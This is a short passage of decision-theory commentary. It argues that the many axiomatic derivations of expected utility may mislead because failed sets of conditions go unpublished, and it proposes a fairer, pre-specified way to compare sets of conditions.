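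Unsuccessful attempts would be informative too, but journals rarely publish the conditions a theorist tried and discarded before finding a proof. The long list of derivations of expected utility would be impressive if most natural-looking sets of conditions led to it. It would be much less impressive if most sets led nowhere, or to a broader class of rules, and theorists then added whatever they needed to reach expected utility, as Jeffrey admitted doing with one axiom.

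*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* is unusually candid about this. It maps combinations of rules for evaluating gambles with rules for making choices over time, and marks many of them as "open". It explains that this label describes the author's search and is not evidence that the combination works. The label is not evidence that the combination fails, either. In a fairer comparison, people with no stake in the answer would fix a list of conditions in advance, then work out which combinations imply EU theory, which imply a rival and which imply neither. Even that comparison would not be neutral, because the count would depend on which conditions were listed and how finely they were divided.
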